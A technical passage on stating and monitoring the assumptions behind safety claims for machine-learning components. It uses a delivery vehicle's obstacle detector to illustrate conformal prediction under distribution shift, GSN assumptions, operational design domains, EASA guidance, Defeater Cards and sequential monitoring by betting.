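*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) covers cases where the groups are known but their proportions are not. The method trains a classifier to estimate which group each new case belongs to, and weights the calibration groups accordingly. The guarantee then depends on an assumption about the classifier. In its weakest form, the assumption is that the classifier's estimate of each group's share is right on average in every possible deployment. A clock would be enough to tell day from night, but it is harder to say what would identify "streets with many children".

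Calibrating separately for night and day removes the need to know their proportions, because if coverage is at least 90% within each group, it is at least 90% in any mixture of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the general principle that coverage at every input would protect against every change in how common the inputs are. Coverage within a few groups protects only against changes in the groups' proportions, so the distribution of data within each group must stay the same.

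### Guarding against every nearby distribution

Engineers who do not know how the streets will change can try to guard against every change up to a certain size. They choose a radius $\rho$ and set the threshold so that coverage is at least 90% for the worst distribution within that distance of the recordings. The new assumption is that the real shift is no larger than $\rho$. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes an earlier method of this kind, which uses a family of distance measures called f-divergences.

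A guarantee that covers a large radius requires a very high threshold. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the f-divergences, is the average over the new scenes of the logarithm of how many times more common each has become. By this measure the evening shift has size $0.5\ln 10 + 0.5 \ln 0.526 \approx 0.83$. To keep misses at or below 10% under every shift of that size, only about one recorded scene in 100,000 may lie above the threshold. With 999 scenes, no finite threshold can guarantee this. Total variation is even more restrictive, because a radius of 0.1 already allows an extra 10% of scenes that the detector cannot recognise at all.

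Later methods guard against a narrower set of changes. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) uses likelihood-ratio weights for changes in the inputs and uses the radius only for changes in the relation between inputs and answers. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) allows a small disturbance to every case, such as a slightly dirty lens, together with an arbitrary change to a few, such as a scene unlike any in the recordings. The engineers still have to choose the radius, and they cannot determine it from the calibration data.

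### Estimating the loss from unlabelled data

Correia and Louizos try to estimate the loss of coverage from data collected in use. They regard total variation as impractical to estimate from samples alone, so they turn to optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become another. For scores, this 1-Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. If $\Delta(\alpha)$ is the change in coverage at target $1-\alpha$, and $p$ is the density of the calibration scores, then

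$$\int_0^1 \Delta(\alpha)\,d\alpha \le \Big[\max_s p(s)\Big]\, W_1.$$

The left-hand side is an average over all possible targets, so a small value does not rule out a large loss at the 90% target that a particular safety case uses. (Correia and Louizos also derive bounds for a single target, but found them less useful for correcting the threshold.)

Computing $W_1$ directly requires the correct answers for the new data. Correia and Louizos avoid this by bounding the unknown scores. A classifier gives a score to every possible answer, so the true answer's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. These bounds always hold but are wide. Narrower bounds use the scores of answers drawn from the model's predictions and of answers drawn at random. They rely on the assumption that the true scores lie between these two distributions, which Correia and Louizos observed in most cases but cannot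 guarantee. The assumption can fail when a model is confidently wrong, because the model may then assign the right answer a lower probability than a random one.

They tested both brackets on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage such as fog and noise. They used 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled damaged ones, and chose weights that minimised the estimated loss.

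| Severity of damage | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, narrow bracket | Average answers per set, uncorrected | Average answers per set, narrow bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7% | 94.8% | 2.7 | 29.4 |
| 3 | 58.7% | 93.5% | 3.3 | 123.3 |
| 5 | 29.8% | 84.0% | 3.3 | 265.5 |

The correction recovers much of the coverage, but at severity 5 coverage is still below the 90% target and each set contains hundreds of answers. The bracket that always holds did worse there, at 74.7%. The uncorrected sets hardly grew while coverage fell from 79% to 30%, so a user watching their size would have had little sign of trouble. Correia and Louizos caution that their correction can make results worse when there is little or no shift. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) takes another approach without labels, bounding the loss by assuming that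 the score changes no faster than a fixed rate as the input changes.

### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Gibbs and Candès drop all assumptions about how the data arise. In their method, adaptive conformal inference, the system adjusts its own target after each case. Let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if the vehicle missed obstacle $t$ and 0 if it did not. The next threshold uses the target

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

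where $\gamma$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the value of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès use for $\gamma$, every miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which makes the vehicle more cautious. Every detected obstacle raises it by 0.0005. The two effects balance when the vehicle misses one obstacle in ten.

If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the vehicle reports an obstacle everywhere, cannot miss the next one, and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it goes above 1, the vehicle reports nothing, misses the next obstacle, and $\alpha_t$ comes back down. So $\alpha_t$ never leaves the range from $-\gamma$ to $1+\gamma$. Since misses and detections move it by fixed amounts, their proportions have to stay close to balance:

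$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $181/T$. After 1,000 obstacle scenes it is 0.181, so the miss rate over the whole period could be as high as 28.1%. After 10,000 scenes it is 0.0181, so the miss rate is at most 11.8%.

This guarantee holds for any sequence of scenes, even one an adversary has arranged, but only if the vehicle receives feedback after each scene on whether it missed something. Share-price forecasts can be checked the next day, but a vehicle that drives past a child it failed to detect may never receive that feedback.

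The long-run average also does little to protect people on the street in any particular hour. If the detector misses none of 900 easy daytime obstacles, $\alpha_t$ climbs from 0.1 to 0.55. If it then detects nothing after dark, it misses 123 obstacles in a row before $\alpha_t$ falls below zero and the vehicle starts treating everything as an obstacle. All of these misses happen on the same evening, but the miss rate over all 1,023 scenes is 12%, well within the bound.

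Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices and showed four stocks, out of twelve, on which a fixed target had clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's "local" coverage stayed close to 90% throughout, but Gibbs and Candès measured it over windows of 500 trading days, or about two years.

Their early result on shorter periods assumed that the size of the shift was known, the data followed a particular kind of random process, and the model was never refitted. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), drops these assumptions, but its result applies to local coverage only if coverage varies smoothly with the target. The method in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reacts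 faster by revising past errors as new data arrive, but its guarantee is again a long-run average.

### What happened under real shifts

Mehrtens and colleagues tested whether a conformal guarantee still holds when images come from different clinics. They trained five neural networks to recognise tumours in small patches of tissue images from three clinics, and calibrated them on 1,000 patches, repeating the calibration ten times for each network. On new patches from the same clinics, the networks were 97.6% accurate and the guarantee held. It failed on patches from two other clinics. It also failed on patches from the original clinics when the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue were changed, which is easy to overlook because every image still looks familiar.

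Recalibrating on 1,000 patches from the new clinics restored the guarantee without retraining the networks. But somebody had to label those patches, and would have to label more for each new clinic.

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied a more abrupt change, the COVID-19 pandemic, using eight tasks from one set of supply-chain records, such as predicting the terms of payment or the sales office for an order. Lee trained the models, which combine many decision trees, on data from before February 2020. Lee then calibrated them on half of the records from February to July 2020, checked them on the other half, and tested them on later records. Lee ran each task 50 times with different random seeds and a coverage target of 90%.

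The same upheaval affected all eight tasks, but the average loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Coverage for payment terms fell from 90.8% to 13.7%, and two other tasks lost more than 70 points. Four tasks lost between 8 and 19 points, and coverage for the sales office stayed at 99.9%. When Lee repeated the exercise on data from 2018 and 2019, the losses were between 6 and 143 times smaller.

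Lee also ran three standard tests for distribution shift, and all three detected a shift on every task. None of them could tell the catastrophic cases from the harmless one, as their correlation with the loss of coverage was at most 0.19. One reason is that the shift was enormous by any general measure. A classifier trained to separate old records from new ones succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, which puts the total variation distance close to 1. The bound on raw data would therefore have guaranteed nothing for any of the eight tasks, including the one that lost almost nothing. (For another of the tests, the population stability index, Lee counted any value above 0.002 as a detection, while the usual threshold is 0.1. That test was bound to raise many alarms.)

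The damage depended more on which inputs the models relied on. Two of the three worst cases relied mainly on the sales document number, and hardly any of those numbers appeared in both the training and the test data. Lee proposes measuring the share of a model's total reliance on its inputs that falls on the most important one. This share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage on the eight tasks, and 0.85 after Lee added eight other data sets. It is a promising check to run before deployment, but the evidence for it is limited. Lee's 40% warning level came from the original eight tasks and wrongly flagged the sales-office model. The correlation was also only 0.43 for neural networks, the kind of model in the delivery vehicle.

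Adaptive conformal inference recovered 47 to 72 percentage points of coverage on the three worst tasks, but on one of them it did so by listing 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. Lee considered only one of the three still usable.

### Promising a gradual decline

A safety case could promise that its guarantee will weaken gradually, so that a small change in the data reduces coverage a little and a larger change reduces it more. *C-GRPO* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds in training language models, presents its total variation bound this way, with coverage declining gradually from full validity to no control. For the delivery vehicle, the promise would be a miss rate of at most 10% plus the size of the shift.

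That promise is true, but the person who approves the vehicle cannot act on it without a number for the shift. "The distance will stay below 0.05" is an assumption about the world, just as "no distribution shift" was, though it is weaker and so will be true more often. Although the guarantee weakens gradually as the distance grows, the distance can grow suddenly, and the evening rounds would violate the new assumption on their first night.

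The company could try to measure the distance instead of assuming a limit. This is hardly feasible with raw images, and Lee's results suggest that the distance would be a poor guide to the harm. It is feasible with scores if somebody labels scenes from the new rounds, but then the company can simply count the misses. A sample of 300 labelled obstacle scenes would put the miss rate at about 53%, give or take six points, without any theorem about distances.

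The promise works best for a change that the company can identify and measure. If only the proportions of day and night scenes change, and not the scenes themselves, the total variation bound gives a miss rate of at most 20% as long as night scenes make up no more than 15% of the total. The direct calculation gives a limit of just under 16%. An assessor can judge whether a 20% miss rate is acceptable, and the company can stay within the limit by controlling the hours when the vehicle operates. Neither calculation covers conditions that are new to the vehicle, such as snow.

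## How to state the scope of a safety claim

A limit on night scenes protects nobody if the person who plans the delivery rounds doesn't know about it, so the company has to write such limits into the safety case in a form that other people can find, check and act on. Safety engineers have standard ways of recording conditions, but these do not ensure that the conditions are adequate.

### Context and assumptions

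Many engineers draw their safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, the reasoning that breaks a goal into smaller ones, and circles hold evidence, which GSN calls solutions. Arrows with hollow heads connect a goal to the conditions attached to it, which may be context (a box with rounded ends) or an assumption (an oval marked "A").

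Context specifies what a goal is about. For the goal "the detector misses at most 10% of obstacle scenes", the context would include the definition of an obstacle scene, a map of the streets and the hours of operation. An assumption is a statement the authors treat as true without arguing for it, such as "scenes on the streets have the same make-up as the recordings".

The distinction matters when a condition fails. If the hours of operation are context and the vehicle drives outside them, the claim does not cover that trip, and whoever sent the vehicle out has broken the terms of its approval. If the mix of scenes the vehicle encounters changes, it may still be operating as approved, but the claim is no longer supported.

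Engineers can often choose whether to state a condition as context or as an assumption. "The vehicle drives only in daylight" is context that the company can enforce with a timer, whereas "Few obstacles appear after dark" is an assumption that somebody has to keep checking because nobody can enforce it. It is usually safer to control a condition than to assume it. GSN does not require engineers to do this or to state conditions precisely, so a diagram with "normal conditions" in its context box is valid.

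### The operational design domain

For a road vehicle, the most important context is the operational design domain (ODD), the written list of conditions that engineers design the system for, such as road types, weather and speed. Aviation has adopted the idea more recently. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) describe *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* as the first rigorous account of ODDs for aircraft products that use machine learning.

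EASA defines an operational domain for the whole system and an ODD for the learned component inside it. For the delivery vehicle, the operational domain might be the town's streets between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., without snow, at up to 20 km/h. A camera measures none of these directly, so the detector's ODD needs further parameters, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The range for one parameter can depend on another. For example, the highest permitted speed might fall as the light fades.

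EASA allows the component's ranges to be narrower than the system's. The vehicle may then drive in conditions where its detector has no supported claim, and the safety case has to explain what protects people there. Some conditions, such as season or type of weather, have to be described in words, and EASA expects experts in the field to review those too. All of this assumes a system with clear boundaries. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that general-purpose AI models mostly lack them.

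### Too narrow and too vague

Engineers can make almost any claim true by narrowing its scope. Suppose the company limits the 10% figure to dry roads, a high sun, a clean lens, streets without roadworks and hours outside the school run. If each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold only 59% of the time. The claim may be well supported, but it doesn't cover the other 41% of the vehicle's hours. A claim limited to the 999 recorded scenes would be certain, but it would be useless to an assessor judging how the vehicle will drive anywhere else.

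A claim limited to "normal conditions" has the opposite fault, because no accident has to count against it. If the vehicle fails to detect a cyclist against a low sun, the engineers can decide afterwards that a low sun is not normal.

One way to test the wording is to ask two people who did not write it to sort the same hundred video clips into those inside the scope and those outside. They should not know which obstacles the detector missed. The wording is too loose wherever they disagree.

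A condition can also be precise but impossible to use. "No pedestrian is hidden behind a parked van" is always either true or false, but the vehicle cannot determine which. If the vehicle uses its obstacle detector to check a condition that the detector's performance depends on, a single fault can make both the detector and the check fail.

### What researchers state and what they leave out

The survey by Li and colleagues shows which conditions researchers tend to write down. They searched 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024 (43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on assurance during operation) for phrases such as "assume", "provided that" and "subject to", and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. For each assumption, they recorded the guarantees it supported and any stated consequences of its failure. They then labelled every item by subject, sometimes with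 more than one label, which gave 637 labels for assumptions and 496 for guarantees.

| Subject | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | |
| Modelling (how engineers simplify the system, and whether the model is faithful) | 53.8% |
| External constraints (surroundings, people, faults, outside tools) | 19.0% |
| Physical (dynamics, actuators, starting state, timing) | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |
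| **Guarantees** | |
| Safety | 27% |
| Robustness | 11% |
| Resilience (recovering from faults, degrading gracefully) | 4% |

The remaining guarantees mostly concerned feasibility, performance and reliability. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for feasibility or performance guarantees. This is worrying for anything like the delivery vehicle, whose safety depends on what its camera can detect. The low figure for resilience means that few guarantees concern what a system does after something goes wrong.

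These figures describe research papers, and the safety cases of deployed systems may be better. Li and colleagues also warn that their search favoured papers with explicit guarantees, which probably over-represents modelling, and that their broad "system abstraction" label may have included some assumptions about sensing. The 8.5% could therefore be too low, but only a large error would change the conclusion.

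They make four recommendations. Researchers should state whether a guarantee depends on where the system starts. A braking guarantee might hold only if the vehicle begins below 20 km/h and at least six metres from the obstacle, and the paper should then give that region and show how the result changes with its size. Papers should put numbers on the sensing they need, such as limits on noise, delay and lost measurements, or a minimum detection rate for the most critical kinds of object. For neural networks, they should report at least some basic quantities, such as how fast the output can change with the input. Finally, they should identify each source of randomness and state the guarantee in the PAC form

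$$\Pr_{\mathcal D}\big[\Pr_{\Omega}[\text{guarantee}] \ge 1-\alpha\big] \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the collection of data and $\Omega$ is what happens in operation. Written this way, the figure cannot hide the luck involved in drawing the calibration set.

### An entry for the night-scene assumption

Li and colleagues wrote for researchers. A safety case also has to work years later, for people who never met its authors, so each assumption needs an entry that they can act on. A usable entry contains a statement that observations could show to be false, the claims that depend on it, the evidence for it, an observable sign of failure, an owner and the consequence of failure. For the original service, before anybody proposed evening rounds, it might look like this:

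| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | In every calendar month, at most 5% of the obstacle scenes on the vehicle's rounds occur between sunset and sunrise. |
| Claims that depend on it | The detector misses at most 10% of obstacle scenes; the remaining misses rarely cause serious injury; the vehicle is acceptably safe. The braking claim does not depend on it. |
| Evidence | The timetable puts at most 4% of any month's driving time after sunset, including in December. In the recordings, obstacles were about as frequent per hour by night as by day. |
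| Sign of failure | More than 5% of a week's driving time falls after sunset, or people watching a random sample of the month's footage find that more than 5% of obstacle scenes are at night. |
| Owner | The operations manager, who approves changes to the timetable. |
| Consequence of failure | The detector missed all 50 recorded night scenes and 49 of the 949 day scenes. With 15% night scenes it would miss about 19% of obstacles, and with 50% about 53%. The 10% claim would be unsupported. |

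The detector's own log cannot provide the sign of failure, because a detector that misses every obstacle at night records none of them. The share of night obstacles in its log would stay at zero however many evening rounds the company added. The clock and the human viewers do not have this problem. A quantity that a company tracks in this way to test a claim is called a safety performance indicator. The operations manager is the owner because the safety engineers might not learn of the evening rounds until after they had started.

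The consequence field may be the most valuable, because whoever fills it in has to look up the detector's performance at night. After finding 50 misses out of 50, most engineers would remove night operation from the ODD and have a timer enforce the limit, and the assumption would become context.

The entry covers only the proportion of night scenes. The day scenes must also keep resembling the recorded ones, and this condition needs a separate entry because it can't be checked with a clock.

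### Comparison with Defeater Cards

In June 2026, Gohar and colleagues proposed Defeater Cards, which address the same problem by documenting defeaters, the doubts that could undermine a claim. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, and arranged them on a one-page form under the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. The form records which claim the defeater casts doubt on, how it was found, what triggers it, how severe it is and what risk remains after mitigation.

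The main example is a drone that combines radio signals, radar and a camera to avoid other aircraft. Its safety case treated three sensors as more reliable than one. The card records that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors, and that the resulting confusion delayed evasive action in two of eight test flights. It also shows that the argument assumes sensor noise is the same in all surroundings. The mitigation keeps the camera from pointing near the sun, which would help with glare but not with the radar clutter also listed on the card. A reviewer can spot this mismatch because the cause and the remedy are on the same page.

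Most of the card's fields have a counterpart in the assumption entry, but the card has no field for an owner. Its "who" field covers the people or tools that found and reviewed the defeater, and Gohar and colleagues advise recording their expertise instead of their names. That helps an auditor judge the review but does not make anyone responsible for watching the timetable. The card also has a version number, a status and room for rejected arguments, and the entry above would be better with all three.

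The two can work together, since one assumption may have several defeaters. The night-scene assumption could fail because the company adds evening rounds, because winter deliveries run late or because a new cinema draws crowds after dark. Each defeater could have its own card linked to the same entry. Evidence for the cards is limited, because Gohar and colleagues filled in two detailed examples and published twelve more but have not yet tested whether other people find more defeaters with the cards than without them.

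### What EASA asks of learned components

EASA's current guidance is the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning, from March 2024. EASA asks applicants to define the ODD's parameters, show that their data are complete and representative, and give quantifiable bounds on how well the component's performance carries over to new data.

Completeness means that the data cover every part of the ODD. One method EASA suggests is to divide each parameter into ranges, splitting the domain into boxes, and count the data points in each. Even six parameters with five ranges each give 15,625 boxes, and the 999 recorded obstacle scenes could fill at most 6.4% of them. EASA accepts that assessing completeness takes several methods and, in most cases, considerable expert judgement.

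Representativeness means that the data are independent samples in the right proportions. For simple quantities such as brightness or time of day, EASA points to standard statistical tests. It wants applicants to set the requirements for choosing a test beforehand, so that they do not pick one because it gives a favourable result. Images are harder because nobody can list every possible background. The evening rounds show why data should be both complete and representative. With 50 night scenes, the recordings may cover time of day completely, and they were representative of the original service, but they do not represent a service in which half the obstacles appear at night.

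EASA accepts bounds from a large separate test set for the time being, because complexity-based bounds are often too loose for neural networks. Learned components may not, at first, be used at the two highest design assurance levels, which are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, and they may not keep learning in service. Applicants largely decide how to satisfy the guidance, which *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls an open question because EASA does not specify tools or processes.

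Binding rules are not yet in place. In November 2025 EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal was due in 2026 to add the specifications to the rules for each branch of aviation, but a status paper for a September conference (EASA, 2026) lists only the first. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a third issue of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present.

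The industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are writing it jointly as ARP6983/ED-324. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but the deliverables list of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, shows it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The Air Current reports that the first version will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay frozen afterwards. The streets can still change after the detector is frozen.

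### The assumptions nobody lists

A list of assumptions leaves out any that nobody thought of, such as the assumption that the lens is clean. These have no owner and no listed sign of failure. If most of the dangerous assumptions are of this kind, a long and tidy list may only make the assessor overconfident.

A structured search can find some of them. Engineers could use Li and colleagues' labels for assumptions as a checklist, asking of every claim how sensing, timing, human behaviour or a fault might make it false. "Sensing" would probably have led them to the lens. They could also compare the data with the situations the system could meet. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, does this for a neural network that keeps an uncrewed aircraft on a runway's centre line. The training runs covered ordinary trips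 down the runway, but none in which the aircraft joined it halfway along. This comparison works well for parameters that somebody has already named, such as position, but it would not reveal that the wing camera gets dirty unless dirt is one of them. Vague questions do not help either, and Gohar and colleagues complain of published defeaters that amount to "Unless it doesn't work."

Independent reviewers may think of things that the safety case's writers did not, especially if they have different experience. A postman could tell the company more about the town's back lanes than another machine-learning engineer could. But reviewers can examine only what they see, and a company that wants to look thorough can fill its list with trivial doubts. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking" and name third-party assessment as one possible remedy.

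Incident data can reveal problems that nobody imagined. In both of the detailed examples by Gohar and colleagues, tests revealed the problem, in flight trials for the drone and in the laboratory for a DNA-based circuit. Filling in the cards then helped identify the assumptions behind the failures. But something has to go wrong first, which is too late for a rare and severe failure. Near misses and other operators' incidents help, but only if somebody noticed and reported them.

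Incident records can also give a rough idea of how much is missing from the list. Under the standard Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next incident has a new cause is about the number of causes seen exactly once, divided by the number of incidents. If a trial produces 40 near misses and six causes occurred only once, that chance is about 15%. The estimate doesn't account for severity. It also assumes that future near misses come from the same source as past ones, so it is least reliable just after the streets have changed. It still gives the company a reason not to call its list complete, and a figure to record beside the residual doubt.

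## How to detect that an assumption has failed

A list of assumptions protects people only if somebody finds out when one stops being true. An assumption monitor checks for evidence of this during operation. For the delivery vehicle, it could track the images going into the detector, the share of obstacles that the detector misses, or the assumed condition itself, such as the time of day or the state of the lens. The choice determines whether, and how soon, the company would find out about the evening rounds.

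The fastest way to detect a failed assumption is usually to monitor the condition it depends on. A timer that adds up driving after sunset would show within the first week that the vehicle had passed the 5% limit, and anyone who checked the new timetable would know before the vehicle left the depot. Neither check needs labelled footage or has to wait for the detector to miss something. But this kind of monitoring covers only the conditions that somebody has listed. A light meter, for example, would not detect a new model of scooter. A breach also does not show whether the detector has become any worse.

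### Monitoring the inputs

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the data engineers used to build a system, and it can detect changes that nobody listed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review for safety engineers, uses road signs to distinguish several situations. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because the engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

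A car that encounters the Chinese sign is operating outside the conditions of its approval. When it encounters the European signs, it is operating as approved, but the safety case is wrong about what the car can do. A warning that an image is unfamiliar does not distinguish between these cases, and a sign that was in the training data may not trigger a warning at all.

Checking images one at a time would probably not reveal the evening rounds either. The recordings include 50 night scenes, so a new night image may not look unusual. Only the proportion of night images has changed, and a monitor has to analyse many images together to detect that.

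*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to detect changes in a system's inputs without labels. A neural network is trained to tell recent inputs from older ones. If nothing has changed, it can do no better than chance. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by about 1.46 after each correct guess and by 0.54 after each wrong one, and raises an alarm at 100. Reaching 100 takes at least 13 guesses, even if the network is always right.

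The monitor was tested in a flight simulator on camera images from an aircraft taxiing along a runway. It detected added image noise after an average of 14.9 steps and a move to an unfamiliar airport after 21.7, while an older method took 38.1 and 62.8 steps, respectively. Neither method raised a false alarm in the trials without such changes.

Hindy and colleagues run a second monitor on the system's outputs to help find the cause. They expect a worn sensor to change the images but not the pattern of the aircraft's deviations from the centre line, whereas a new airport should change both. This helps in deciding whether to replace a camera or collect more data, but it relies on the system still producing sensible outputs. For example, a dirty lens that hides obstacles would change the delivery vehicle's outputs too.

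For the evening rounds, suppose the network compares one old image with one new image and has to pick the new one. If it can recognise only day and night, it can be right at most 72.5% of the time, and the alarm then comes after about 44 pairs. If instead a new kind of scooter makes up 5% of obstacle scenes and the detector misses every one, the overall miss rate rises from just under 10% to over 14%. But even a network that recognised every new scooter would pick the newer image only 52.5% of the time. With these multipliers, the score tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time, so the monitor would probably never react.

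It would react to yellow kerbs, which do no harm. Standard shift tests showed the same weakness in Lee's COVID-19 study.

### Testing by betting

The company can avoid this problem by monitoring the miss rate itself. People watch a random sample of footage, mark the obstacles, and check whether the detector reported them. It is hard to tell when a run of misses is more than bad luck, especially if somebody looks at the figures every week. A conventional test with a 1% chance of a false alarm, repeated each week on fresh data, has about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

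Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a method called testing by betting, which allows people to look as often as they like. An imaginary gambler starts with wealth $W_0 = 1$ and bets that the system's error rate is above its target. After each labelled case, the wealth becomes

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 + k(L_t - \alpha)\bigr),$$

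where $L_t$ is the loss on that case, $\alpha$ is the target and $k$ is the size of the bet. The gambler has to choose $k$ before seeing the result, and $k$ must lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$ so that wealth cannot become negative.

For the delivery vehicle, the loss is 1 for a missed obstacle and 0 for a detected one, and the target is 0.1. With $k = 2$, each miss multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.8 and each detection multiplies it by 0.8. If the true miss rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 2.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1$, so the gambler breaks even on average, and at any lower miss rate the gambler loses on average. Wealth can grow steadily only if the detector misses more than 10% of obstacles.

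The company raises an alarm when wealth reaches 100. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) states the general form of Ville's inequality, which implies that a non-negative process that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a $1/a$ chance of ever reaching $a$. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

This is because no stopping rule can raise gamblers' average wealth above the 1 they each started with in a fair or unfavourable game. If many gamblers each stopped on reaching 100 and kept the money, and more than 1% of them reached it, those gamblers alone would bring the average above 1.

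The argument requires only that the expected loss at each step, given everything that has happened so far, is at or below the target. The scenes don't have to be independent or come from one distribution.

With a miss rate of 53%, as on the evening rounds, the alarm typically comes after about 11 labelled obstacle scenes. Six misses and five detections give a wealth of $2.8^6 \times 0.8^5 \approx 158$. Labelling is slow and expensive, so the table shows how long the alarm takes if people label only one obstacle scene in 100.

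| True miss rate | Labelled scenes before the alarm | Obstacle scenes on the street by then | Obstacles missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | about 11 | 1,100 | 580 |
| 30% | about 30 | 3,000 | 900 |
| 20% | about 170 | 17,000 | 3,400 |
| 15% | usually no alarm | – | – |

If the vehicle meets 200 obstacle scenes a day, the alarm for the evening rounds comes after five or six days, plus labelling time. At a miss rate of 20%, the alarm takes about 12 weeks. The 1% guarantee limits only false alarms, not the harm people suffer before a justified alarm.

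The sample also has to be random. If the company labels only the scenes in which the vehicle braked, it will find hardly any misses. Sampling is even harder when a system can refuse difficult cases, because the company may never find out what would have happened in the cases it refused.

### Small changes and late changes

The last row of the table follows from the size of the bet. With $k = 2$, wealth tends to shrink whenever the miss rate is below about 18%, even if it is above the 10% that the safety case promised. For a miss rate $p$, wealth grows fastest with $k = (p - 0.1)/0.09$, so 2 is the best bet for a rate of 28%. At 15% the best bet is about 0.56, and even then the alarm takes around 380 labelled scenes. A small increase in the miss rate is hard to tell from chance, whatever method the company uses.

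Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so Timans and colleagues adjust the bet as they go, using the mean and variance of the losses so far. They tested the method on a classifier of everyday photographs, gradually mixing in pictures of house numbers that it should have flagged as outliers. A plain running average of the losses followed the true error rate well but raised too many false alarms. Betting kept false alarms within the limit but detected real failures later.

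A change takes longer to detect after a long quiet period. With $k = 2$ and a miss rate of exactly 10%, wealth typically falls by about 9% per labelled scene, because a fair game can still ruin most players while a few win a great deal. After 1,000 ordinary scenes, wealth would be around $10^{-42}$. If the evening rounds began then, the gambler would have to win all of that back, so detection would take about 230 labelled scenes instead of 11. Dai and Bouguelia (2018), in *Testing exchangeability with martingale for change-point detection*, describe the same downward drift in tests that bet against exchangeability, and remedy it by adding up the winnings instead of multiplying them.

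*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves the problem by starting a new bet at every step. In one version, wealth returns to 1 before the next bet whenever it has fallen below 1, so old losses no longer count. The guarantee is weaker, because a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm. The paper therefore bounds the average time until that happens, which is at least 1,000 labelled scenes for an alarm level of 1,000. At that level, the evening rounds would trigger the alarm after about 16 labelled scenes, however long the vehicle had been in service.

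They demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's scores from 2010 to 2018. They set the monitor to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, which is more than ten regular seasons. It detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

For a vehicle that should run for years, the restarting version is better. A safety case that uses it must include a warning that false alarms will occur and roughly how often, because staff who expect none may stop taking alarms seriously.

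### Ignoring harmless shifts

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) presents a monitor that ignores harmless shifts and that engineers can check continuously. Some earlier researchers had proposed retraining a model whenever its data stopped looking like independent draws from one distribution. Podkopaev and Ramdas objected that many such changes do not affect performance, and that needless alarms make a system expensive to run. Vathy Kamulete had proposed a test with a similar aim in 2021, but engineers would run it once, for example at the end of a year.

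One method compares the system's error rate before and during deployment. Before deployment, engineers use labelled data to calculate an upper limit on the normal error rate. During operation, a monitor calculates a lower limit on the current error rate, using a technique that stays valid however often the results are checked. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, such as five percentage points.

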